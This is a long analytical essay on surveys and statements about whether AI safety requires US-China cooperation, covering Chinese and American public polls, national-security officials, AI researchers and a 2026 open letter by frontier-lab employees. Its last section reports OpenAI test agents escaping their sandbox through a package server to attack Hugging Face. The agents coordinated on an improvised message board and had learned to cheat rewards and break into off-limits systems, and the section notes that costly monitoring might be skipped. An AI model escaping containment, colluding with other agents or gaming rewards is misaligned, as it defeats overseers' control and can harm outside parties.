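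The question was about chips and asked people for one preferred response, so someone who wanted both retaliation and talks had to choose between them. The share who want to talk to Washington about AI may therefore be higher than the 4% who chose talks. In the same survey, 57% expected the two countries to eventually reach a balanced trade agreement. Respondents seemed to think that pressure was a better way to get a deal than asking for one.

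Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues report the same mixture in *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, based on a survey from April to June 2025. Only 17% of Chinese people saw the United States as a friend, but a majority wanted Beijing to combine cooperation with containment in its approach to Washington. With public opinion like this, the Chinese government could sign a limited agreement on AI without pretending that the rivalry was over.

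Chinese people also remain optimistic about AI, which may reduce demand for strict limits. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) reports that 69% think AI's benefits outweigh its risks. That is lower than the 80% of students who expected more good than harm and the 78% of Chinese respondents who saw more benefits than drawbacks in a 2022 Ipsos poll. But Xinhua, China's state news agency, doesn't identify the survey behind its figure, so the difference doesn't show that Chinese optimism is fading.

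### Which country people think is ahead

The London consultancy Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about AI in a poll released in June 2026. In 11 of the 15, a clear majority thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability and innovation, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. South China Morning Post's *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (2026) reports that this belief extends to important American allies.

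Public opinion is a poor measure of who leads in frontier models. David Sacks estimated in the same month that the United States was still ahead, and few respondents can have compared the best systems of both countries. Respondents may have been thinking of the cheap Chinese models they can use, or of Chinese technology in general.

The belief that China is already ahead still matters for the unilateral view, because people who hold it have little reason to feel protected by an American lead.

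## Survey evidence from the United States

Pollsters have questioned Americans about AI many times, but none of the polls below included the question Corvino and Li asked the students in Beijing, whether AI can be safe without China's cooperation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) includes a related question, but it covers only how AI will affect relations between the United States and China over the next ten years.

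Most of the American survey questions are about leading the world in AI, how much speed people would give up for safety, or agreements with other countries. The answers don't measure opinions about what safety requires, because a person can support an agreement without thinking it necessary.

### How much Americans want to lead

In late June, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how important, if at all, it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Of those surveyed, 43% called it extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not important at all.

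In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Of the respondents, 37% chose 10 and 72% chose 6 or higher (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025).

The two surveys may not disagree much. A 6 on RAND's scale is only one point above the middle, so "crucial" is a strong word for it, and RAND's 72% is probably closer in meaning to the 77% in Pew's survey who thought leading was at least somewhat important. If only the strongest answers count, 37% chose the top score in RAND's survey and 43% chose one of the top two answers in Pew's.

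Neither question required people to give anything up or compare leadership with other goals. A poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, allows some comparison. It was conducted from September 24th to 28th, 2026, and asked how important several goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 people rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

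Competing with China ranked below all the other goals the newspaper lists, including economic growth and protecting the environment. This order is more informative than any single figure because people could call every goal important. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in the same poll, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and only 8% too slowly. Even among Republicans, 54% said it was developing too quickly.

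Support for American leadership in AI varies by party and age. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican called it extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. The age gap was wider, with 56% of people aged 65 and over giving one of those answers, compared with 26% of those under 30.

People may also want the United States to lead for reasons that have little to do with safety. RAND found that people more familiar with AI gave American leadership a higher score, even after controlling for sex, education and age, but were no more worried about China leading. RAND infers that people who know the technology want the United States to seize AI's opportunities, and that fear of a Chinese lead comes from wider views about China. If so, an American who wants to win the race doesn't necessarily hold the unilateral view, because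 they may never have thought of winning as a way to make AI safe.

Many Americans don't believe the United States leads in AI. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced, 12% thought the United States was, 18% considered the two about equal, and a third weren't sure. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports that only 15% of Americans surveyed by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) were confident that their country would have the most advanced AI in a decade.

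### What people would give up for safety

Pollsters learn more about priorities when they make people choose, but the result depends on the alternative they offer.

Gallup and SCSP, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to promote American competitiveness, asked American adults whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The rules were chosen by 80%, while 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Republicans chose the rules almost as often as Democrats did (79% compared with 88%).

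This choice didn't mention China or falling behind. It also referred to "maintaining" rules, which suggests that the rules already exist, so some respondents may have thought they were choosing to leave things as they were.

In December 2025, Fox News (2025) asked registered voters which of two options should be the top priority for American policy on AI development. Eighty percent chose "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States", and 19% chose "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations".

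The question made voters choose between two options that aren't opposites, so a voter who wanted to stay ahead of China without rushing had to pick one goal over the other. The word "careful" is also attractive, since hardly anyone recommends careless development. The result is good evidence that few voters think racing should be the main aim of policy, but it doesn't show that 80% would accept a Chinese lead.

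Another Fox News poll suggests that people can give the cautious answer for different reasons. In May 2026, Fox asked voters whether regulation should put protecting the public interest or promoting innovation first. The cautious answer again led by 80% to 19%, but the age pattern had reversed. In December, voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to choose the slower approach (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In May, 88% of the older group put the public interest first, compared with 66% of the younger group (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

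The results probably reversed because the polls offered different alternatives to caution. Pew found that older Americans care more about leading the world in AI, so an option that promised to beat China probably tempted them more than one that promised innovation. Each poll had about 1,000 respondents, so the figures for one age group are rough. Still, the reversal suggests that the 80% who want caution may not be the same voters when the alternative changes.

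The polling company Change Research stated the trade-off more explicitly in April 2026, when it asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter rules for AI even if this might mean losing the lead to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority did, and that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. Swartz, the company's head of product, gives no percentages for this question, so the result can't show how many people the mention of China turned against stricter rules.

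In a September 2026 poll for Politico, 63% of respondents thought there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet they were divided over whether it was acceptable to slow down, and possibly fall behind other countries, to reduce that risk. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's finding that Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise keeping the lead.

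A person who fears extinction might still reasonably oppose an American slowdown, thinking that the danger would remain if China carried on. Some of those who rejected a slowdown may therefore agree with the cooperation view, since they object only to acting alone. Others may not have taken a "real possibility" very seriously. The poll can't distinguish between these two groups.

Later that month, Quinnipiac University asked a similar question without mentioning the cost, and offered four options for what AI companies in the United States should do. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 30% of adults wanted the companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. According to Elbalad News, an Egyptian outlet, 14% preferred the current pace and 5% a faster one. CBS News'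 *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Taken literally, the 77% who chose one of Quinnipiac's two cautious options supported a unilateral slowdown, since the options had American companies slow down or stop without requiring China to do the same. Probably not all of them had considered what China would do, especially since Politico's respondents split when the question raised falling behind other countries. That mention of other countries may not explain the whole difference between the polls, because Politico asked whether a slowdown was acceptable, while Quinnipiac asked which of four options people preferred.

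Quinnipiac also found, according to Elbalad News, that 81% thought safety should have priority over staying ahead in the innovation race, and that 69% thought it important for the United States to keep competing with China in AI. The Korean journalist 최 gives the same figures, from a sample of 1,202 adults, in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*. That article, however, describes the alternative to safety as the pursuit of innovation. Choosing safety over staying ahead means accepting that a rival might overtake the United States, but respondents who chose it over innovation may have been thinking only of fewer new products. The 81% is therefore solid evidence that Americans put safety first, and weaker evidence that they would accept falling behind China.

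Many of these people are probably thinking of misuse when they ask for safety. In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. People who worry mainly about misuse have a good reason to care about Chinese open-weight models, but Quinnipiac's question about pace was only about American companies.

### Agreements with other countries

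Fox News came closest to asking Americans about cooperation when it polled 1,002 registered voters from May 15th to 18th, 2026. Balara reports that 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently, a difference within the 3-point margin of error. About 6 in 10 Democrats favoured coordination, about 6 in 10 Republicans favoured acting independently, and independents split evenly.

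The question did not specify which "other countries", so a voter who wants the United States to join Britain and Japan against China would give the same answer as one who wants Trump to sign a deal with Xi.

Gallup's survey described the potential partners more clearly, and support for working with foreign partners was higher. In that survey, 42% of adults wanted the United States to advance its AI technology with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, and 19% with a smaller group of its closest allies, so 61% favoured some kind of partnership. Another 14% wanted the country to advance the technology on its own. None of the options Vigers and Lall describe included China, and the question was about developing AI, not making it safe, so someone could have chosen the broad coalition because it seemed the best way to beat China.

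Americans may also support worldwide limits on AI without wanting to negotiate them. In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American nonprofit, polled 1,040 people about how the country should use its advantage in AI. Half wanted the United States to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and strict testing. Another 23% preferred to build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. People who favor cooperation often want a joint limit on development too, but the more popular option in this poll would rely on American power to impose it.

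### Two questions about an agreement

Two polls from 2026 illustrate how much wording can change the result. In June, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about shared safety standards. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full question. In May, the polling company Morning Consult conducted a poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, that asked Republican voters about a deal with China. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) includes that question.

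| | AIPI, June 10th–11th | ARI, May 8th–10th |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,007 likely voters from all parties | 750 Republican voters |
| Partner | "Other countries", with a mention of allies | China |
| Proposal | The United States would help to "develop shared safety standards" | Trump would "force them to agree to American rules" |
| Reasons in favour | AI risks cross borders, and companies could not escape to countries with weaker rules | Terrorists could not use AI for attacks, AI would never control nuclear weapons, and America would set the global standard |
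| Reasons against | Agreements could constrain American companies while China carries on "without restrictions" | None |
| Support | 55% | 77% |
| Oppose | 26% | 9% |
| Not sure | 19% | 14% |

In AIPI's survey, Republicans were the least likely to support shared standards, at 49%, compared with 55% of Democrats and 60% of independents. The higher headline figure for Republicans (77%, against 55%) came from a different question, so it doesn't show that they are more supportive of international agreements about AI than other Americans.

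The fairest comparison is between the Republicans in the two polls, because it rules out differences between the parties. In polls about a month apart, 77% of Republicans supported ARI's proposal and 49% supported AIPI's. This 28-point gap is much too large to be chance, even though AIPI's poll had only about 340 Republicans.

ARI and AIPI asked about very different deals. ARI's respondents imagined a victory in which a president from their own party made China give way and the United States gave up nothing, and they read no argument against it. AIPI's respondents had just read that an agreement could slow American companies and give foreign governments influence over them, and that adversaries such as China might carry on regardless. Many of them were therefore probably judging an agreement that China hadn't joined.

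AIPI asked about something close to standards among allies, and ARI asked about American rules for China, so neither question measured support for limits that bind both the United States and China. A Republican could, without contradiction, support ARI's deal and tell Fox News in the same month that the United States should act independently, because Trump would hardly need to coordinate if he could dictate the rules.

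These two polls differ in too many ways to show how much each change in wording mattered. Pollsters could find out by splitting one sample at random and asking half about a deal in which China accepts American rules and the other half about a deal in which both countries accept the same rules, with everything else identical.

### Who pays for the questions

Both sponsors campaign for stronger safeguards on AI. TIME describes AIPI as advocating "a more cautious path", and ARI presses the government to regulate advanced AI. In AIPI's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, concludes from the polling that "we need AI legislation now".

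The figures may still be accurate. AIPI publishes its questions in full and often gives the strongest objection to its own position, as it did with shared standards. Some of ARI's questions are less balanced. One asked Republicans whether "Big Tech companies" developing powerful AI "should not be allowed to police themselves", and 82% agreed, which is unsurprising given the wording.

Opponents of regulation can also get a favourable poll result. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked which was the greater risk to American safety, the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI or rapid AI development in the United States. A plurality chose the Chinese lead. The project concluded that this threat can weaken support for restrictions, but also found that only a minority wanted rapid development.

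Sponsors can influence a poll's result through their choice of alternatives, even without loaded words. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters considered a ban on building AI more powerful than today's until research had proved such systems safe. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety measures to the ban by 66% to 21%.

The same voters answered both questions, which described the ban in almost identical terms. Yet 63% preferred a ban in one question and 21% in the other, so campaigners on either side could truthfully cite the poll. AIPI sensibly thinks the 63% were mostly rejecting unregulated AI and weren't especially attached to a ban.

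Another weakness of AIPI's method is that it recruits people from online panels that anyone can choose to join, and weighting can't fully correct for this. Pew and AP-NORC use more representative panels. The difference probably doesn't change the conclusion when support is as high as 80%, but it matters more for a result such as 55%, where a bias of a few points could make a minority look like a majority.

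### An experiment on arms-race messages

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of Oxford University's Center for the Governance of AI tested whether the way people hear about a race with China changes what they want. The experiment was part of a survey of 2,000 American adults, which they described in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They divided people at random into four groups:

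- One group read a nationalist message, which argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Another read a warning that an arms race could lead both countries to use military AI they did not fully understand or control, with catastrophic results.
- A third read a message that appealed to humanity's common interest.
- The control group read none of these three messages.

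All respondents then considered two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. Zhang and Dafoe gave joint research and common safety standards as examples of cooperation.

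The messages had little effect, except for the warning about the dangers of an arms race. People who read that warning agreed more with cooperation than with military investment, while the other groups agreed with both about equally. The nationalist message did not noticeably increase support for investment, perhaps because people had already heard many similar arguments about China.

This experiment is better evidence about the effect of wording than a comparison of separate polls, because the groups differed only in what they had read. But Zhang and Dafoe asked these questions more than four years before the release of ChatGPT, and the questions were mainly about weapons. Americans who have since used AI at work or read about agents attacking Hugging Face may react differently.

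The most useful result today, which doesn't depend on the messages, is that people's answers to the two statements were almost unrelated. Someone who wanted more military investment was about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation with China. Many people supported both, even though Zhang and Dafoe had tried to convey that each option had drawbacks.

### Wanting both caution and a lead

The recent polls have the same pattern. In Gallup's survey, 80% wanted to keep safety rules even if development slowed, and 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. These groups must overlap. Only 20% did not choose the rules, so even if every one of them wanted a lead, another 59% of adults must have wanted both. The same calculation works for other surveys, if everyone answered both questions:

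| Survey | Cautious answer | Answer in favour of competing | Smallest possible share who gave both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly: 80% | Important to have more advanced AI than other countries: 79% | 59% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Focus more on safety review than on AI opportunity: 69% | Put America's advantage and keeping AI from its enemies before developers' freedom: 71% | 40% |
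| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Safety comes first: 81% | Important to keep competing with China: 69% | 50% |

The real overlap is probably larger. People can consistently hold both wishes, because the two conflict only in some circumstances. One way to satisfy both is to slow China down instead of speeding America up. In AIPI's poll, 64% supported restrictions on sharing AI software and hardware with China and other adversaries, and 16% opposed them. Change Research found in March 2025 that a majority of voters wanted to slow China's AI development and a majority preferred stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive, a combination that resembles Amodei's position.

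Many safety measures take little time. A company can test a model for a few weeks, or protect it better against theft, without losing a race that lasts years. Better security also helps preserve the American lead, which may be why 70% of AIPI's respondents supported compulsory cybersecurity measures for companies that develop powerful AI. A voter can therefore want both this kind of safety and a lead over China with little conflict.

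The words "lead" and "important" are also vague. Someone who tells Gallup that being ahead is important may consider many other things more important. When AP-NORC asked about goals separately, far more people rated human control as highly important than said the same of competition with China. Most Americans would apparently like the country to be ahead in AI, but they don't see that as the main purpose of AI policy.

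Wanting AI to be safe and wanting to stay ahead of China conflict if safety requires a pause longer than the US lead. In that case, an agreement that both countries kept would be the obvious way to satisfy people who want a long pause but fear falling behind. But poll questions about slowing down either leave out China or are worded as if it will keep going, so they can't show how many people would change their minds if China stopped too.

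## What experts and officials believe

Experts and officials influence AI policy much more than the average voter does, but there is just as little direct evidence of their views on this question. None of the surveys below included a question on whether AI can be safe without cooperation between the United States and China. Some experts have signed statements that address the subject more closely, but these are harder to interpret than surveys.

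A survey counts the people who disagree, while a signed statement shows only that its signatories accept the wording. If 1,000 employees sign a letter and 20,000 don't, some of the 20,000 may object to it, but others may agree with it and not have signed because they never saw it or feared for their jobs. The respondents to all of these surveys are also unrepresentative to some degree, which can make the results misleading.

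### Officials in the United States

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers between April 30th and July 15th, 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and senior intelligence officials. The rest were mostly academics and technical experts who work closely with the defence establishment.

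IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest other people, and offered $150 to those who finished. This was a good way to reach busy officials, but people who already cared about AI were more likely to take part, so the sample was probably unrepresentative. More than 93% of participants had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, supported the survey. Its open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence had over 50,000 signatories, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. IST says its supporters don't determine its conclusions.

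The respondents' median forecast for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. Their median forecast for superintelligence was 2038, although 20 of them thought it would never be developed.

They disagreed much more about loss of control. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 15% to 75%. At least half of the respondents therefore thought this unlikely, although *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that Tkeshelashvili described them at the launch event as "very confident" that it would happen.

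Respondents were less worried about a catastrophe. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would kill more than 10 million people before 2050. Many respondents must therefore have thought AI could escape human control without causing a disaster on that scale. Some described people gradually losing oversight as they handed more work to machines, which is very different from a swarm of agents taking over the internet.

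IST also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both this question and the one about the likelihood of a catastrophe. Of these, 45% put the risk above the range they found acceptable, 16% within it and 39% below it. IST therefore slightly overstates the result when it says that most experts think the risk exceeds their own limit. The survey closed a few days before OpenAI published its account of the attack on Hugging Face, so opinions may have changed since.

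The survey included several questions about China or international agreements:

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| AI's effect on the risk of escalation between the United States and China | Increases it: 54%; reduces it: 7%; uncertain: 27%; other: 12% |
| Whether the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons | Yes: 61%; no: 10%; uncertain: 17%; other: 14 people |
| The lack of international norms for military AI | Concerned: 66%, the most for any diplomatic risk listed |
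| International coordination as a way to reduce catastrophic risk | Effective: 44%, the least for any measure listed |
| Whether competition over AI in nuclear command systems will intensify an arms race (specialist section) | At least moderately concerned: 72% |
| How arms control should address AI in nuclear systems (specialist section) | Confidence-building measures: 72%; bans on specific uses: 62%; AI to help verify treaties: 59%; informal norms alone: 26%; leave AI out: 5% |

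42 people, mostly experts on defence or on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, answered the specialist section on nuclear weapons.

Support for arms control was broad, and most of the 14 people who answered "other" supported it with conditions. Some doubted that governments could design or enforce such agreements, and others wanted non-binding norms first. But the question was about weapons and didn't name a partner country. An official could want a treaty on autonomous weapons and still think American laboratories can develop AI safely whatever China does.

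The question about reducing catastrophic risk is more relevant. Respondents had the most confidence in testing models, followed by technical safeguards, and the least in international coordination. The share who thought testing effective is 79% in IST's summary but 74% in its detailed results, perhaps because IST counted unsure respondents differently. International coordination ranks last in both.

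That ranking is some evidence against the idea that most of these officials hold the cooperation view, since people who think safety depends on coordination would probably rate it highly. But the question didn't separate whether coordination would work from whether governments could achieve it. An official who thinks a treaty with China would be the best protection but that Beijing would never sign one might give coordination a low score. The answers were also spread across the whole scale, so there was no consensus that coordination is useless.

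On the general trade-off between speed and safety, 38% of these officials chose a balanced approach, 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed. In a Gallup poll, 80% of Americans said they would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, but Gallup offered no middle option, so the two results don't show whether officials are less cautious than the public.

At the launch event, Hamza Chaudhry of FLI urged the government to start talking to China in detail about AI and nuclear, biological and cyber risks. This was his own recommendation, not a result of the survey.

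Local politicians have thought less about the international side of AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys, after the release of ChatGPT. But 26% answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflict, more than for any other question, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Many of these officials probably had no settled opinion about cooperation with China.

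### AI researchers

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked AI researchers about rivalry between the United States and China, but not about whether safety requires cooperation. In September and October 2019, they contacted people who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 (17%) responded. The results are now mainly of historical interest.

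Each researcher rated problems randomly selected from a list of 13 by how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage them over the next ten years, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). Reducing the risks of US-Chinese competition over AI came last, at 1.77. The American public had given it 2.52 in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, which asked a similar question.

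This is one of the few points on which experts and the public can fairly be compared. Nationality could explain part of the gap, since the researchers came from many countries, but those with a first degree from an American university still gave only 1.90. Those with a first degree from China gave 2.26 and those with one from Europe gave 1.59, though the difference between the American and Chinese groups could be due to chance.

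Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers may have thought the risks were real but that companies and governments couldn't do much about them. That is possible, but the public gave a much higher rating when asked a similar question. Researchers may have been less worried about China, or more worried about other things. Of the researchers, 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority.

The survey also asked researchers how much they trusted various institutions to shape advanced AI in the public interest, again on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave the European Union 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74, and trusted scientific associations and international research bodies such as CERN, the European physics laboratory, even more. They had little trust in the American or Chinese governments. Researchers working in the United States gave the American military only 0.73, while the American public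 gave it 1.56. Chinese technology companies scored lower than every American company listed except Facebook.

Researchers with these views might be more comfortable with an international scientific body than with a deal between two governments. But whom they trust is weak evidence of what they thought safety required. Someone who distrusts the Chinese government might conclude that an agreement would be worthless, or that the world badly needs one with inspections.

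Very few respondents did research in China, so the survey can't show what researchers there thought. Respondents who had taken their first degree in China trusted Chinese companies more than those educated in the United States did, and saw less difference between Chinese and Western companies.

A newer survey helps explain why researchers might disagree about cooperation, although none of its nine statements about AI safety concerned relations between countries. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he contacted. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstated them.

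Field found that the experts' beliefs formed two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool its users can control and another that saw it as an agent that might resist control. Thirty-five percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Researchers who believe this have little reason to think that preventing loss of control requires China's help. Those who reject it could prefer either a treaty or, like Aschenbrenner, a long American lead.

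### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28th, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it, and that society might therefore need "the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

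The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The blogger Simon Willison gave a total of 1,324 a few days later. Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

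Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies. OpenAI said that AI development might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. It hoped to help work on the necessary tools alongside other laboratories and the open-source community, with the US government leading. Employees of Google and Meta also signed, but their signatures don't commit their employers.

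The letter never mentions China. Its closest statement is that competitive pressure discourages each company and each country from slowing down on its own. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises the argument as saying that no company or country can slow down alone. This is stronger than the letter's wording, since discouraging a slowdown doesn't make it impossible.

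The signatories said only that society "may need" the option of a slowdown, not that AI will be unsafe without one. A person could sign because they believe the United States and China must agree on limits, or because they want a precaution against a danger they consider unlikely. Someone who thought an agreement among American allies would be enough could also sign.

Some signatories added comments, and these show how much they disagree. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, collected several:

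- Dean Ball of OpenAI thought that the United States and China seemed to be all that was needed to begin with, and that coordination didn't have to start worldwide.
- Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, came closest to the cooperation view. He wrote that nobody is willing to stop alone, so "to survive we must coordinate to slow down".
- Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to start with more transparency inside the United States, but also to build the capacity for international agreements that countries could verify.

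John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, wrote on the letter's website that he would like laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, even before the US government gets involved.

The vague wording probably helped the letter attract so many signatures. Fortune (2026) called the language "notably careful and slightly vague", and thezvi praised it for distinguishing preparing for a slowdown from demanding one. But the vagueness also means that the number of signatures doesn't measure support for the cooperation view.

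Critics attacked the letter from both sides. Nate Soares of MIRI thought it played down the danger of extinction. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* said the signatories had ignored that only the United States and China are at the frontier, and predicted that any agreement would slow only the American side. The criticism about China is partly fair. An international effort without China could still develop useful tools, but it couldn't set the pace of AI development worldwide.

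A group of state legislators made a stronger claim in a September statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). The legislators, who had led work on what they called the country's three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety, wrote that coordinated efforts to pace AI development are "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe. This is close to saying that cooperation is necessary, but they were calling for an agreement among AI laboratories, not a treaty between governments.

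### Who takes part and who can speak

Support for the letter varied between companies. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi quotes, compared each company's first-day signatures with its number of employees on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's, and 1.9% of Google's and DeepMind's. Half of the signatures he counted came from Anthropic employees.

The low percentages don't show that most employees opposed the letter. People had very little time to sign, and the LinkedIn figures may include staff who don't work on AI models. The differences between companies are also hard to interpret. Anthropic may employ more people who worry about AI, but signing is easier when the chief executive has already signed. Nearly a quarter of the first-day signatories were anonymous, which suggests that some saw a risk in giving their names.

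Dialogues between scientists select participants in a similar way. Researchers who dismiss fears of extreme AI risk are unlikely to attend, and organisers have little reason to invite them. The statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety therefore can't show how common the signatories' views are among their colleagues.

Political pressure also affects what people say, in different ways in the two countries. Chinese leaders publicly support international cooperation on AI, so a Chinese scientist can call for it without much risk. Saying that the Communist Party is racing recklessly, or that China should slow down first, would be much more dangerous. An American academic can criticise either government, but an official in the Trump administration might hesitate to call publicly for the kind of global rules the president has rejected.

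IST avoided some of this problem by keeping answers confidential. Mauro reports that Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who worked on the survey, said at the launch that many respondents were serving in the US government at the time. A foreign or independent organisation would find it much harder to get equally frank answers from Chinese officials, who might doubt any promise of confidentiality.

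It is also hard to learn what employees of Chinese AI companies think. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* names seven companies whose staff signed the July letter, six American and one French (Mistral). The absence of Chinese companies from this list is very weak evidence about opinion at DeepSeek or Z.ai. The letter was a request to the US government, and a Chinese engineer who agreed with all of it would have had good reasons not to sign.

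## Whether rivalry causes the danger and whether a lead relieves it

The employees who signed the July letter thought competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down. If they are right, rivalry between the United States and China may be making AI more dangerous, which would be a good reason to cooperate. Supporters of the unilateral view can answer that a country far enough ahead has time to be careful. The accidents and pauses of 2026 provide some evidence about the effects of rivalry, and measurements of the lead show how much time it could give the leading country.

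### What went wrong at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during a test of how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model the company never meant to release, could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that protect its public products to see everything the models could do. The agents had no direct internet access, but they reached the internet through Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages.

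In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some of the tasks may have been impossible, and the agents kept working on them for a very long time and left messages that drew other agents away from the test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside Artifactory. Training had made such behaviour more likely, because models had sometimes earned rewards by cheating or breaking into off-limits parts of the system.

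OpenAI does not list competition among the causes, but it could still have been one. A company investigating itself has little reason to report that it rushed, and some of OpenAI's decisions look hasty in hindsight. On June 27th, a security alert led staff to the message board, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5th, they found signs that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. They took it offline and rebuilt it. The cyber tests resumed on July 7th, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

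The staff may have been rushing, or they may not have understood what they saw. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't see the significance of the agents' messages at the time. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the company learned of the break-in only a week after it happened.

The computing power needed for monitoring may have mattered too. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the system adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A company that is short of computing power and afraid of a rival has a reason to go without such monitoring. Competition could plausibly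 cause an accident this way, but nobody has shown that it caused this one.

### What went wrong at Anthropic

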